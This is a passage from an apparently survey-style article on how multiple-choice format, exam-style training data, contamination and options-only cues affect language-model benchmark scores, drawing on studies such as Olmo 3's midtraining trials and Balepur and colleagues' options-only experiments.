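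A model's random starting point can also affect its score. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) replaced the last layer of a small Qwen model with random numbers and retrained the model 80 times on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, changing only the random starting point. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, some runs scored near zero because the model failed to give a valid letter, while the others scored 25% or more. With more than 20% MMLU, every run scored about chance or better. Near the threshold, two models with identical exposure to the format can therefore get very different scores.

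This failure still occurs. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) describes a compressed model that answered "A" to 13,852 of MMLU's 14,042 questions and scored 22.97%. That score reflects little more than how often A is the correct answer, and the researchers switched to scoring the text of the answers.

To handle models on both sides of the threshold, Gu and colleagues recommend scoring each model both ways and keeping the better result. This rule can change how much models appear to have improved. The Allen Institute advertised a 24-point improvement on MMLU for OLMo-7B-0424 over its predecessor, OLMo-7B. Under the rule, OLMo-7B gets 40.5% from cloze scoring and OLMo-7B-0424 gets 54.4% from multiple-choice scoring. The improvement is then 14 points, which is still the difference between a cloze score and a multiple-choice score.

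### How much a cloze score can hide

The main objection to the cloze evidence is that cloze scores vary little among strong models. Two models could then get similar cloze scores even though one has considerably more knowledge, and the difference in their letter scores would reflect that gap.

Cloze scores level off. In tests by Gu and colleagues, Llama 3 70B, one of the best open models of 2024, scored 93.7% on ARC-Challenge with letters and 69.0% with cloze, which is nearly five times as many errors. They also collected published results that show how cloze can hide a difference between models. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which used cloze for ARC-Challenge, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B scored about the same, at 59.4% and 60.2%. Meta's own figures, which used letters, were 67.6% and 78.6%. Llama 3 8B had more than four times the training compute of Llama 2 13B, so it probably did know more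 than the cloze scores suggest.

The same pattern is stronger in later models. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formulations on 22 models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral families. Without solved examples in the prompt, the models averaged 63.6% on MMLU with letters and 40.1% with cloze. On ARC-Challenge, they averaged 77.8% with letters and 41.5% with cloze. Questions that depend on their options may explain some of the difference, but apparently not all of it. The researchers had a classifier send questions to cloze scoring if, by human judgement, an option completed the question naturally. On average, this lowered MMLU accuracy by 7.9 points compared with always using each model's better formulation.

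The table shows how much of the gap between two models remains when scoring switches to cloze. For each pair of base models, it gives the second model's lead on MMLU in points, calculated from the detailed scores that Lee and colleagues report with no solved examples and with five.

| Pair | Letters, no examples | Cloze, no examples | Letters, five examples | Cloze, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
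| Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B | 7.7 | 3.3 | 9.2 | 4.6 |
| Mistral 7B and Mistral Small 24B | 18.2 | 6.1 | 17.5 | 11.0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B and Qwen3 14B | 28.1 | 9.8 | 28.1 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B | 11.3 | 1.2 | 11.8 | 9.2 |

Qwen3 8B's advantage over Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU seems to come mostly from knowledge or memorised answers rather than skill with the format, but the last row shows that cloze scoring without examples can easily suggest otherwise. With no examples, Qwen3 8B leads by 11.3 points with letters and by only 1.2 with cloze, which looks like a format effect. With five examples, its cloze lead is 9.2 points. The examples show what kind of answer to give, and with them most of the lead appears even without options in the prompt.

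Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues evaluated models on MMLU with five examples. In the four pairs above, the cloze lead with five examples is 50% to 78% of the letter lead. If the newer models' 6.8-point lead had reflected knowledge, we would expect a cloze lead of roughly 3.4 to 5.3 points, but the actual difference was 0.8. This estimate is rough because the models and prompts differed. However, part of the letter lead in these pairs may come from skill with the format, in which case knowledge carries over to cloze scores better than the percentages suggest. The levelling off of cloze scores therefore probably can't explain why the newer models' lead vanished.

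The same two models also differ on HellaSwag, where Qwen3 8B leads only when the models answer with letters. With ten examples, Llama 3.1 8B scores 78.8% by cloze and Qwen3 8B scores 76.7%. With letters, Llama 3.1 8B falls to 53.8% and Qwen3 8B rises to 85.5%, so Qwen3 8B goes from about 2 points behind to almost 32 points ahead. Qwen3 8B may have been trained on more exam-format text of every kind, or on questions much like HellaSwag's. Either way, format effects this large still occur in models released after 2024.

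However, a low letter score can reflect a failure to recognise the task rather than a lack of practice. With no examples, Qwen3 8B scores 29.2% on lettered HellaSwag, close to chance, but a single example raises its score to 84.5%. The model could already match endings to letters but needed the example to recognise the task.

The evaluator's software can produce the same symptom. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, scored Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways, all with lettered options. Three gave scores between 75.2% and 77.2%. The fourth gave 21.1%, because the prompt was formatted as a chat and the program looked for the letter at a position where the model wasn't going to output it. A comparable mismatch lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 12.6 points and Mistral 7B's by only 1.6. An evaluator who compared the three models with that method would have found large differences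 in apparent knowledge that came entirely from the scoring.

The formulation also affects which training data developers choose, since they often train small models on several candidate datasets and keep the dataset whose model does best. Qian and colleagues compared six 2-billion-parameter Norwegian models, identical except for their training data, under two reasonable evaluation set-ups, one using cloze and the other letters. The set-ups ranked 12 of the 15 pairs of models differently, and the dataset that came first with cloze came last with letters. The set-ups also differed in several other ways, so the formulation may not explain all of this. In a wider comparison of 26 such models, cloze gave the more dependable signal, while letters became increasingly competitive for models with 7 billion parameters or more. A developer who relied on letters too early might choose the dataset with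 the most quiz pages.

### What the practice questions teach

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare their adjustment to altitude training. At the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and athletes came to see it as an excellent way to prepare. Similarly, the researchers argue, evaluators can't stop developers from preparing models for a test, so they should give every model the same preparation.

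One objection to the adjustment is that practice questions may improve a model's knowledge as well as its technique. Athletes likewise kept training at altitude because they believed it made them better runners. If the newer models did have more knowledge, and training on 100,000 questions gave the older ones some of what they lacked, the adjustment would erase a real difference between them.

The content of the questions makes this unlikely for MMLU. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) notes that MMLU's training data is mostly about reading comprehension, while the test covers general knowledge. The answer to a reading question is usually in the passage, so the model learns few facts that could help with a law or chemistry question. The paper treats this mismatch as a weakness of the adjustment, since practice should match the test. It also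 reports that the same base model can get substantially different scores after fine-tuning on different sets of reasoning problems, so the choice of practice data can affect which model ranks higher. Its alternative uses reinforcement learning at test time and needs no training set.

Practice could still improve how well a model retrieves what it already knows, as in the experiments with invented people and countries. *WildSci* (2026), which trained models on multiple-choice science questions by reinforcement learning, offers some evidence that such practice teaches more than the layout. By the fifth training step, a program could extract an answer from 89% of the model's replies to MMLU-Pro questions, and within 20 steps it could do so for about 95%. Accuracy continued to rise long afterwards, which *WildSci* attributes to better reasoning. But giving an answer in the right form is much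 easier than reliably binding every option to its letter, so the model could still have been learning to bind options, or picking up cues, during those later steps.

Training on multiple-choice questions sometimes raises cloze scores too. When Alyafeai, Pieler and colleagues (2024), in *Arabic Stable LM*, turned a small Arabic base model into a chat model, its cloze score on an Arabic counterpart of MMLU rose from 41.1% to 45.5%. The tuning data included multiple-choice dialogues that a language model had written from the pretraining text. The five Jais models each lost between 2 and 5 points on the same test when their developers turned them into chat models. The dialogues were only part of the tuning data, so they may not have caused the gain, but the result illustrates that cloze scores don't measure knowledge alone.

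Scoring the 56 models by cloze again after their practice would help show what they had learned. If the older models' cloze scores rose more than the newer models' scores, the older models had learned facts or retrieval from the questions as well as the format. But the case for a format effect doesn't depend on the adjustment, because the newer models had almost no lead under cloze scoring before any model had practised.

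### A date in place of a dose

The November 2023 cutoff is an imperfect substitute for how much exam-format text each model was trained on, which nobody measured. OLMo-7B, from January 2024, falls in the newer group, but Gu and colleagues found that it did better on MMLU with cloze scoring than with multiple-choice scoring. Llama 2 13B, from July 2023, falls in the older group but already did better with multiple-choice scoring. Mixing models that were and weren't trained on the exam format would normally make the estimated effect too small, so the true effect of that training may be larger than 7 points.

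The result doesn't depend on the exact month used to separate older models from newer ones. The newer models led by 7.4 points on MMLU when the dividing line was September 2023, and by 5.6 when it was January 2024. Equal practice reduced these gaps to 1.4 and 1.1 points.

Dividing the models by language gave an even larger gap. Models trained on both English and Chinese led those trained mainly on English by 9.2 points, and by 0.9 after equal practice. This grouping overlaps with the division by date, but it puts the Baichuan and InternLM models, many of them from before November 2023, in the stronger group and Gemma and Llama 3 in the weaker one. The developers of the bilingual models may have used more exam text, or started earlier, but the comparison can't show whether they did.

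Around the same time, developers also got better at filtering web pages and began to train small models for much longer. Neither change easily explains a lead that appears only when the prompt includes the options, but the two may have offset each other in the cloze scores. For a fixed amount of compute, training a small model for very long is less efficient than training a larger one for less time, so the newer models should have had slightly lower cloze scores. They matched the older ones, perhaps because their data was better. Equal cloze scores at equal compute therefore don't mean that pretraining data had stopped improving.

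The newer models' extra practice also went beyond exams. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with no answer options, they led by 19.1 points at equal compute, and fine-tuning every model on about 600,000 mathematics problems removed that lead as well. Instruction data with dialogues and worked solutions could have taught the newer models much of what they needed for both tests. Fine-tuning the older models shows that multiple-choice questions are enough to produce a 7-point gap on MMLU, but it doesn't show that the newer models' lead came from the same kind of text.

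## What happens when exam-format text is added to training

The comparison of newer and older models couldn't measure how much exam-format text each model had read. A developer can control that amount by training copies of one model on different data, and any difference in scores beyond chance then comes from the data. To separate the effect of layout from that of content, the developer has to train both copies on the same facts, written as questions with lettered options for one and as ordinary prose for the other. The developer can then score both copies by letter and by cloze to see whether any gain remains when the options aren't shown. Most of the relevant experiments change layout and content together, so each gives only part of the answer.

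### How common quiz pages are

A realistic dose of exam-format text depends on how much the web already supplies. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of cleaned web text into 24 topics and 24 page formats. The formats include tutorials, FAQs and question-and-answer forums such as Quora, but not quizzes or exams. Quiz pages would probably be classed as tutorials, which include courses such as Khan Academy's, or as structured data, so they can't be counted separately. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) labels 24 trillion tokens by topic, format, complexity and quality. Users can filter documents by these labels, but counting quiz pages would still require a label specific to them.

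Two figures allow a very rough estimate of how common exam-format text is on the web. The classifier that Yue and colleagues trained on exam problems found 18 million documents in Common Crawl. In *Olmo 3*, the technical report on the model of that name, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) count 9.67 billion web documents in their cleaned and deduplicated collection. If the two collections were alike, question pages would make up about 0.2% of documents. They aren't quite alike, many of the 18 million documents have no listed options, and the classifier must have missed some documents that do. Still, exam-format text is probably a small part of the natural web, and developers can easily exceed that share when they add their own.

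### Selecting pages that help with benchmarks

Developers can also change format exposure without writing any questions, by choosing web pages according to their effect on benchmark scores. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 tiny models on different mixtures of page types, measured the probability each model assigned to the right answers to MMLU and HellaSwag questions, and used the results to predict the best mixture for each benchmark. The MMLU mixture contained far more academic writing and more question-and-answer forums than the web as a whole, while the HellaSwag mixture strongly favoured tutorials.

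They then trained 1-billion-parameter models on 29 billion tokens, using mixtures aimed at both benchmarks at once. The table shows the percentage correct.

| Training data | MMLU | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary proportions | 30.3 | 62.2 | 34.0 | 57.5 |
| Topics reweighted | 31.4 | 70.3 | 40.6 | 56.2 |
| Page formats reweighted | 31.7 | 65.8 | 35.9 | 60.9 |
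| Both reweighted | 32.7 | 69.7 | 38.8 | 60.1 |

These gains probably have little to do with answering by letter. The evaluation followed the standard of Gu and colleagues, which includes both formulations, but a model this small with so little training would almost certainly score at chance when answering by letter, so the reported scores are very likely cloze scores. On the two science exams, the choice of topics also mattered much more than the page formats, as we would expect if the models were learning science.

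Filters that select pages for quality have a similar effect. FineWeb-Edu, which keeps pages that a classifier rates as educational, raised the MMLU score of the same kind of model from 30.3 to 34.3. Wettig and colleagues got 63% of that gain by copying only the filter's proportions of page formats and picking pages at random within each format. The filter favours knowledge articles, tutorials, academic writing and question-and-answer forums. If quiz pages fall into those categories and rate as educational, a developer who filters for quality unintentionally increases the model's exposure to exam-format text.

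The experiment separates topic from page type, but not exam layout from exam content. Academic articles and personal blogs, for example, differ in the facts they contain as well as in how they present them. A better test would require removing the quiz pages from the corpus, or rewriting them as prose, and then scoring the models both ways.

### Forum threads rewritten as flashcards

Ettinger and colleagues, who developed Olmo 3, tested exam-format text more directly. They kept question-and-answer data out of pretraining, partly because it tends to have "an outsized impact on evaluation results" and would have confused their comparisons of other data sources. They added it in midtraining, a 100-billion-token stage after nearly 6 trillion tokens of pretraining.

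To decide what to include, they ran short trials. In a typical trial, they continued training a model on 5 billion tokens of a candidate dataset mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, and compared it with a copy trained on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. One candidate was Reddit-to-Flashcards. The team picked out forums on Reddit with academic subject matter and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rewrite posts and their comments as multiple-choice questions, using seven task formats for variety. These were the results, in percent:

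| Test | How the model answers | Web text only | With flashcards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Letter | 55.6 | 58.8 | +3.2 |
| ARC | Letter | 78.1 | 80.7 | +2.6 |
| GenQA | Cloze or short written answer | 53.4 | 52.5 | −0.9 |
| GSM8K | Written solution | 22.4 | 21.2 | −1.2 |
| MATH | Written solution | 6.1 | 4.5 | −1.6 |

GenQA is an average over nine tests, including a cloze version of HellaSwag and short-answer tests such as Jeopardy. Scores on lettered tests rose while the GenQA average fell slightly, as the inflation view predicts.

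Ettinger and colleagues also made lettered versions of five of the GenQA tests by having a language model write distractors. Those versions belong to a group of non-science multiple-choice tests whose average rose by more than 2 points with the flashcards, so the same underlying questions appear in a group that improved and in one, GenQA, that didn't. However, the report on Olmo 3 gives no separate results for the five pairs in this trial. Three of the five are also reading tests that supply a passage, and knowledge from flashcards would do little for those in either format. Jeopardy and Natural Questions, which test general knowledge, would be more useful to compare.

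The flashcard model was also trained on 5 billion fewer tokens of web text than the web-only model, so losses from the missing text could have hidden a gain in knowledge. Another reason the trial can't separate format from content is that the flashcards contained material from academic forums, plus whatever GPT-4o-mini added, that wasn't in the web-only model's training data. A third copy trained on the same forum threads as plain text would have shown how much of the gain came from turning them into questions.

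### What a three-point gain requires

The accuracy formula from the first section shows how little it takes to produce a gain of this size. A score of 55.6% corresponds to knowing and correctly binding 40.8% of the answers and guessing blindly on the rest. Any one of these changes would raise it to 58.8%:

- Option binding improves from about 90% reliable to perfect, with no new knowledge.
- The hit rate on questions the model can't answer rises from 25% to just over 30% because of cues.
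- The share of answers that the model knows and can bind rises from 40.8% to 45.1%.
- About 8% of the test has leaked, if the model gets 95% of the leaked questions right and would otherwise have got 55%.

The ARC result helps narrow this down. On a test where the model knows more, better binding should help more and cues should help less. If binding went from 90% to 100% on both tests, the formula predicts a gain of about 5.6 points on ARC. If better guessing explained the whole MMLU gain, it would add only about 1.6 points on ARC. The actual gain was 2.6 points, so neither explanation fits by itself, but a combination could, and so could better knowledge. These predictions also assume that binding and cues work equally well on both tests, which may be wrong because ARC's questions are simpler.

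Some of the gain could also be due to chance. The team selected datasets by their results in trials like this one, and datasets selected that way tend to look somewhat better than they are.

The final midtraining data contained 5.9 billion tokens of flashcards, or 5.9% of the mixture, in about 101 million short items. Two other synthetic question-and-answer sources brought the total to 13.9%. The flashcards make up only about 0.1% of all the text Olmo 3 had been trained on by the end of midtraining, but they came near the end. Ettinger and colleagues cite evidence that models memorise most strongly late in training, and therefore concentrated their search for leaked test questions on the later stages.

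### What the contamination filter could catch

That search used a tool the team built, called decon. It samples short runs of words from a training document and looks them up in an index of test questions. When it finds a match, it checks the neighbouring text in both directions and computes an overlap score:

O = (total weight of the runs that the document shares with the test question) / (total weight of all runs in the test question)

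Rare runs of words have more weight than common ones, so "which of the following" counts for little. The score also depends on matching answers and passages, and the tool requires a closer match when the text is short. The developers discard any document whose score exceeds a threshold.

This method handles small edits better than a filter that requires 13 identical words in a row, because a question with one changed word still shares most of its runs of words with the original. It still misses thorough paraphrases, such as the reworded programming tasks that Spiesberger and colleagues found in Olmo 3's data. The developers introduced decon partway through their work on the midtraining mixture and don't say whether they had already applied it to the flashcards in the trial.

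They also trained models on the full 100-billion-token mixture with and without the contaminated documents. Scores on MATH and two reading tests, DROP and SQuAD, were substantially lower without them. The tool had removed leaked test questions and also the benchmarks' practice questions, including more than 60,000 DROP training examples, so the lower scores reflect the loss of both.

GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had leaked completely, yet the model trained on the clean data did better on it. The developers of another open model, Marin, had seen the same result and attributed it to the leaked copies being in a different format from the test. If they are right, the wrong format can cancel the benefit of having seen the questions, and the effects of contamination and format exposure are not simply additive.

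Ettinger and colleagues trained a model on the same instruction data with and without the special markers that separate turns in a chat. Without the markers, the model scored 49.4% on GSM8K. With them it scored zero, because it included the markers in its answers and the scoring program couldn't find the result. When ordinary words replaced the markers, it scored 46.0%. This shows that format alone can determine a score, although the problem was in how the model wrote its answers, not in how it chose among options.

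### Question data without lettered options

If exam-format text mainly teaches a format, question data in another format should help a different set of tests. Olmo 3's other trials roughly fit this prediction. For the Wiki-to-RCQA dataset, a language model wrote questions and answers about Wikipedia passages, following instructions like those given to people who write reading-comprehension tests. Adding 4.2 billion tokens of this data raised the GenQA average by nearly 2 points, and the gains were concentrated in the reading tests that the data resembled.

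The third source was a set of question-and-answer pairs from Nvidia's Nemotron collection, which a language model had written from web pages. Compared with web text from the top 5% by quality, it raised GenQA scores by 1.5 points and scores on the non-science lettered tests by 1.9, but made no difference to the science ones. The collection also contains pages that a model had condensed or turned into lists of facts, and these did worse than natural text. This is the closest the Olmo 3 trials come to comparing questions with rewritten prose, and the result favours questions. Because GenQA scores rose as well as those on lettered tests, the result suggests that the questions also improved retrieval. But the parts of the collection may not cover the same pages or facts.

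At full scale, the team tried leaving out all question and instruction data and using more mathematics, code and worked reasoning instead.

| Midtraining mixture | Lettered, science | Lettered, other subjects | GenQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No question or instruction data | 62.5 | 69.6 | 65.9 |
| No mathematics, code or reasoning data | 66.3 | 78.1 | 72.5 |
| Final mixture | 66.4 | 77.4 | 73.1 |

Leaving out the question data lowered scores by 7.8 points on the non-science lettered tests and 7.2 on GenQA, compared with the final mixture. The omitted data included the reading questions with written answers, which help with GenQA, so the drop there doesn't contradict the flashcard trial, where GenQA didn't benefit. The result shows that question data as a whole raises a model's benchmark scores considerably, but not how much of the gain depends on lettered options, or on layout at all.

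### Meerkat and Meditron

Griot and colleagues contrasted two medical models. Meerkat was trained on exam questions, while Meditron was trained on a much larger clinical corpus but improved far less on medical benchmarks.

Meerkat and Meditron differ in more than the format of their training text. Meerkat started from Mistral-7B and Meditron from Meta's older Llama 2, so the two models began with different abilities and different exposure to exams. Meditron's developers continued its pretraining on medical text, whereas Meerkat's developers tuned it only on multiple-choice questions. A language model had written some of those questions from medical textbooks, so Meerkat could have learned medical content from them as well.

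The pair therefore doesn't separate format from content. A fairer comparison would be between two copies of Mistral-7B, one trained on the textbooks and the other on questions written from the same chapters. Internist, a third medical model described by Griot and colleagues, has the same base model as Meerkat, but it can't serve as the textbook-only copy because it was trained on textbooks, general text and exam questions together.

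### A student that never sees the letters

A model that scores each option separately doesn't need option binding. In *LLM Distillation for Efficient Few-Shot Multiple Choice Question Answering*, Sutanto, Santoso and colleagues (2024) trained DeBERTa, a small model that reads a text and outputs a number instead of continuing the text. It reads the question with one option at a time and scores each pair, and the option with the highest score becomes its answer. Because its input includes neither the letters nor the other options, it can't develop a letter prior or choose an option for being unlike the others.

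The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B five sample questions on a subject and had it write 1,024 more, which served as training data for DeBERTa. In one version, DeBERTa learned from the answers that Llama had marked as correct when writing the questions. In another, Llama went back over the finished questions and assigned a probability to each option, and DeBERTa learned to match those probabilities. Its MMLU scores, averaged over five runs, were as follows:

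| Training data | All subjects | Science and technology | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five real questions | 28.9 | 28.7 | 29.8 |
| Generated questions with their original answers | 33.3 | 28.5 | 35.6 |
| Generated questions with Llama's probabilities | 39.3 | 32.5 | 44.3 |

The last two rows separate the effects of layout and content better than most experiments do. Their questions and options come from the same procedure and have the same layout, so they differ only in how well the training signal reflects the right answer. Llama sometimes marks a wrong answer when it writes a question, and reconsidering the options corrects some of these mistakes. The more accurate signal adds 6 points, so more than half of the total gain of 10.4 points comes from what the model learned about the answers.

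The first 4.4 points are harder to explain. They could come from facts in the generated questions, from practice in judging whether an answer suits a question (which five examples can't provide), or from cues that remain when each option appears alone. The gain was absent in science and technology, which could point to cues, since many options there are numbers or formulas with few cues in their wording. But those subjects also require calculation, and a small model learns little of that from a thousand questions.

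Sutanto and colleagues repeated the experiment with a version of DeBERTa that had already trained on a large collection of tasks, including MMLU. Adding the generated questions raised its score only from 47.5% to 48.0%. The earlier training had apparently either provided most of the gain such questions could offer or brought the model near the limit for its size. Either way, the effect of adding exam questions depends heavily on how many the model has already trained on, and results from models without such training shouldn't be applied to current ones without allowing for that.

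### The same questions in other formats

Liu and colleagues found that training models on four question formats made them more consistent than training on multiple-choice questions alone. They kept the questions the same and varied only the format. They put all versions of a question in either the training data or the test data, so no model trained on a reworded copy of a test question from the set. They also balanced the positions of the right answers so that models could not improve their scores by favouring a particular letter.

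Converting every question into four formats makes the training set four times as large, so the improvement might have come from the extra training. To rule this out, the researchers also tried converting only 30% of the questions, which makes the set 1.9 times as large, and compared this with multiple-choice training at a matching scale. Converting 30% often gave most of the benefit of converting everything. Multiple-choice training alone sometimes even made the models' answers less consistent across formats.

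After training on all four formats, GLM4-9B could solve 62% more questions in all four than before. Among the questions it could solve in at least one format, the proportion it solved in all four rose by 35%. Together, these figures imply that the number of questions it solved in at least one format rose by about 20%. So the training not only made the model more consistent across formats but also led to correct answers on questions it had previously failed in every format, although lucky guesses on the true-or-false versions could account for some of these.

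This experiment isolates format more cleanly than the others on exam questions, and its result is evidence against treating a multiple-choice gain as a gain in general ability. It doesn't compare questions with prose, though, because every version is a question. The training and test questions also came from the same six benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA, so the models were trained on the test task more directly than a model trained on quiz pages would be.

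### Testing for format learning directly

In most of these experiments, format learning has to be inferred from the pattern of gains. Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) test for it in *How2Everything* with a task that has no answer options, writing instructions for everyday procedures such as glazing nuts or selling a share in a flat. They extracted 351,000 procedures from web pages classed as tutorials by Wettig and colleagues' format labels, kept 7,000 for testing and used the rest for training. A model receives a goal, a list of resources and a number of steps, and writes the steps. Another language model then checks them for any failure that would prevent the goal from being achieved, such as a missing waiting period or an unspecified cooking time.

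Reinforcement learning on these procedures raised the scores of three models by more than 10 points each, without any consistent loss on 12 standard benchmarks. Chang and colleagues checked whether the models had improved by learning the expected layout, for instance by always producing the requested number of steps, and concluded that this did not drive the gains. They also found that models with better pretraining kept their advantage after the reinforcement learning, which suggests that the training taught more than a style of answer any model can pick up.

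Their check for memorisation is the one most worth copying. They deliberately contaminated the training data and measured the effect, so the result doesn't depend on a search that could miss leaks. Even heavy contamination raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score by only 3 points, far less than the gain from practice.

Neither result carries over directly to exams. A procedure has many acceptable wordings, so having read one version helps less than having read the answer to an exam question. The same 8-billion-parameter judge provided both the training reward and the test score, and its judgments matched those of human annotators only 80.5% of the time, so the models may have learned some of its biases along with the task. But the method would suit the flashcards well. A developer could add a known number of reworded MMLU questions to them, measure how much the score rises, and work out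 how many leaked questions would explain the 3.2 points.

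## Scoring without the question or without the knowledge

The training experiments don't show how much of a gain comes from test-wiseness. Researchers can look for it more directly by hiding the question and showing only the options, or by asking about a subject that doesn't exist. A model with no information about the answer should then score at chance.

### Answering from the options alone

Without its question, the item about the Earth's core lists only basalt, iron, magma and quartz. One examinee might pick iron as the odd one out because it is the only metal. Another might guess that the missing question is about the inside of the Earth, and pick iron because it makes up most of the core. Both get the same options-only score, although only the second used any geology.

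*Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) was the first paper to show that prompted language models do well when they see only the answer options. Earlier researchers had trained models on a benchmark's options, but these models got only 5 to 25 solved examples in the prompt, also without questions. The researchers tested Llama 2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and the small Phi-2 on ARC-Challenge, MMLU and HellaSwag. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the model scored higher than it would have by always giving the most common answer letter. The largest margin was 33 points, for Llama 2 on HellaSwag, where it scored 58.5%.

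Later models have done at least as well. Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Question Really Matter?*, tested 17 base models on six benchmarks, including two sets of Chinese exams, CMMLU and C-Eval. Nearly all kept more than half of their normal MMLU score without the question. InternLM-2.5-7B scored 74.9% on HellaSwag without the passage and 89.2% with it. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, all 12 models scored well above chance on ARC, MMLU and a graduate-level test called SuperGPQA, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC.

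Scores from the options alone vary a great deal with what the options contain. In *PersianMedQA*, Ranjbar Kalahroodi, Karimi and colleagues (2025) report that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 35.6% on questions from Iran's national medical exams when it saw only the options. It did best on medical ethics, at 46.8%, where a phrase such as "informed consent" suggests a right answer and an option to withhold information from the patient suggests a wrong one. Cao and colleagues found that every model stayed close to chance in algebra and logic, where the options are often numbers or "true" and "false".

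### Three prompts that test memory

A model that had memorised the benchmark could also answer without the question. To check for this, Balepur and colleagues wrote three prompts that include the question but give the model no way to choose between the letters:

- The right answer appears four times, so that "iron" stands beside A, B, C and D.
- The four letters appear with nothing beside them.
- The list of options is missing altogether, and the model still has to give a letter.

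A model can beat the baseline on these prompts only if it has memorized the answer letter for that particular question. Across all the models and benchmarks, scores on these prompts beat the baseline only once, by a small margin.

This is good evidence that the models hadn't memorised the answer letters, but it can't rule out other kinds of contamination. A model might have been trained on a quiz page that listed the question's options in a different order or in different words. It could then have memorised "iron" but not "B", so it would fail all three prompts and still pick "iron" from an options-only list. The result from Cao and colleagues has the same limit. When they shuffled the options, the models' average options-only score on ARC-Challenge only fell from 38.4% to 38.2%, so the score didn't depend on the original letters.

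Recent models show little word-for-word memory of exam questions either. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave 12 models the first half of each of 180 medical exam questions and asked for the rest. When the prompt named the dataset and asked for the exact text, 10 of 2,160 completions were nearly verbatim, compared with 4 when the prompt described the text only as a medical exam question.

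### Clues in one option and in the whole list

A clue can sit in a single option, such as the word "always", or in the relation between options, as when one is unlike the rest. Balepur and colleagues separated the two by showing the model one option at a time, without the question, and asking whether it was true or false. They converted the replies into a score that they could compare with ordinary accuracy:

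- If the model accepts none of the four options, it gets 0.25, as if it had guessed.
- If it rejects the right option and accepts another, it gets 0.
- If it accepts *n* options and the right one is among them, it gets 1/*n*.

On ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower when they saw the options one at a time than when they saw all four together, so comparing the options helped them. On HellaSwag, Llama 2 again did better with the full list, but Mixtral and Phi-2 did better with one ending at a time, perhaps because they handled four long endings in one prompt poorly. Balepur and colleagues left Falcon out of this comparison because it did so badly on single options.

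Another way to measure single-option clues is to ignore the question and choose whichever option was most often correct in a set of training questions. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) reports that this strategy scored 28.1% on 3,842 medical exam questions. At least in medicine, then, how often an option was correct on other questions helps very little in answering a new one.

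Cao and colleagues kept each right answer and replaced its three distractors with distractors from other questions on the same subject. Qwen2-72B's options-only score fell from 48.8% to 35.3% on MMLU and from 53.2% to 32.5% on C-Eval. The new MMLU score was still about 10 points above chance, and the model must have got those points from the right answer itself or from general differences between right and wrong answers. The 13.5 points it lost on MMLU depended on the original combination of options.

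Cao and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised those combinations. That is possible, but replacing the distractors also removes most of the hints about the missing question. "Iron" suggests a question about geology when the other options are three materials found in the Earth, but very little when they are a planet, a gas and a type of cloud. The test can't distinguish a model that memorised the options from one that infers the question from them.

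### Working out the missing question

Balepur and colleagues tested the second possibility by having the models write a question that fitted the options and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, this worked about as well as answering directly from the options. Replacing the models' question with an unrelated one lowered scores in 11 of 12 cases, so the models weren't simply ignoring what they had written. The two methods succeeded on the same questions more often than chance would produce, but the agreement was only moderate (average Cohen's kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

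The researchers then read 50 of the questions Llama 2 had invented for ARC, all from cases in which it had chosen the right option. In 43 of these cases, the invented question had an answer among the options, and 42% of those 43 questions meant the same as the original. In one case, the options were all statements about a burning log, and Llama 2 generated a question about what happens to the energy stored in wood when it burns. None of the matching questions had the same wording as the original, which is evidence against simple recall.

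In a separate sample of 100 cases, 28 of the questions Llama 2 invented matched the original, 57 were different but answerable, and 15 had no answer among the options. A person who answered the 57 different questions as well as possible would have picked the original question's correct option 29.3% of the time. Perfect answers to all the invented questions would therefore have scored about 45% (28 + 57 × 0.293), compared with 25% for guessing. Inferring the question from the options can therefore produce a high options-only score even when the questions are carefully written.

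*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* classifies the strategies in 180 answers to ARC questions by models that reasoned in writing but saw only the answer options. The models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements, noticed patterns, guessed at the question, and sometimes used shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it looked like the messiest number. When a model guessed the question and then answered correctly, the guessed question matched the original 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it answered incorrectly, the figures were 9% and 13%. On ARC, shallow cues appeared more often in wrong answers than in right ones.

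Shallow cues do sometimes lead a model to the right answer. One ARC question asks what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model no longer chose the correct option.

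A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it chose its answer. The researchers checked for this by planting oddities in the options, such as a duplicate of the right answer, and found that the models always either mentioned the oddity or changed their answer. They treat the reasoning as soft evidence. Reasoning before answering improved the normal score in most of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, but improved the options-only score in only 15.

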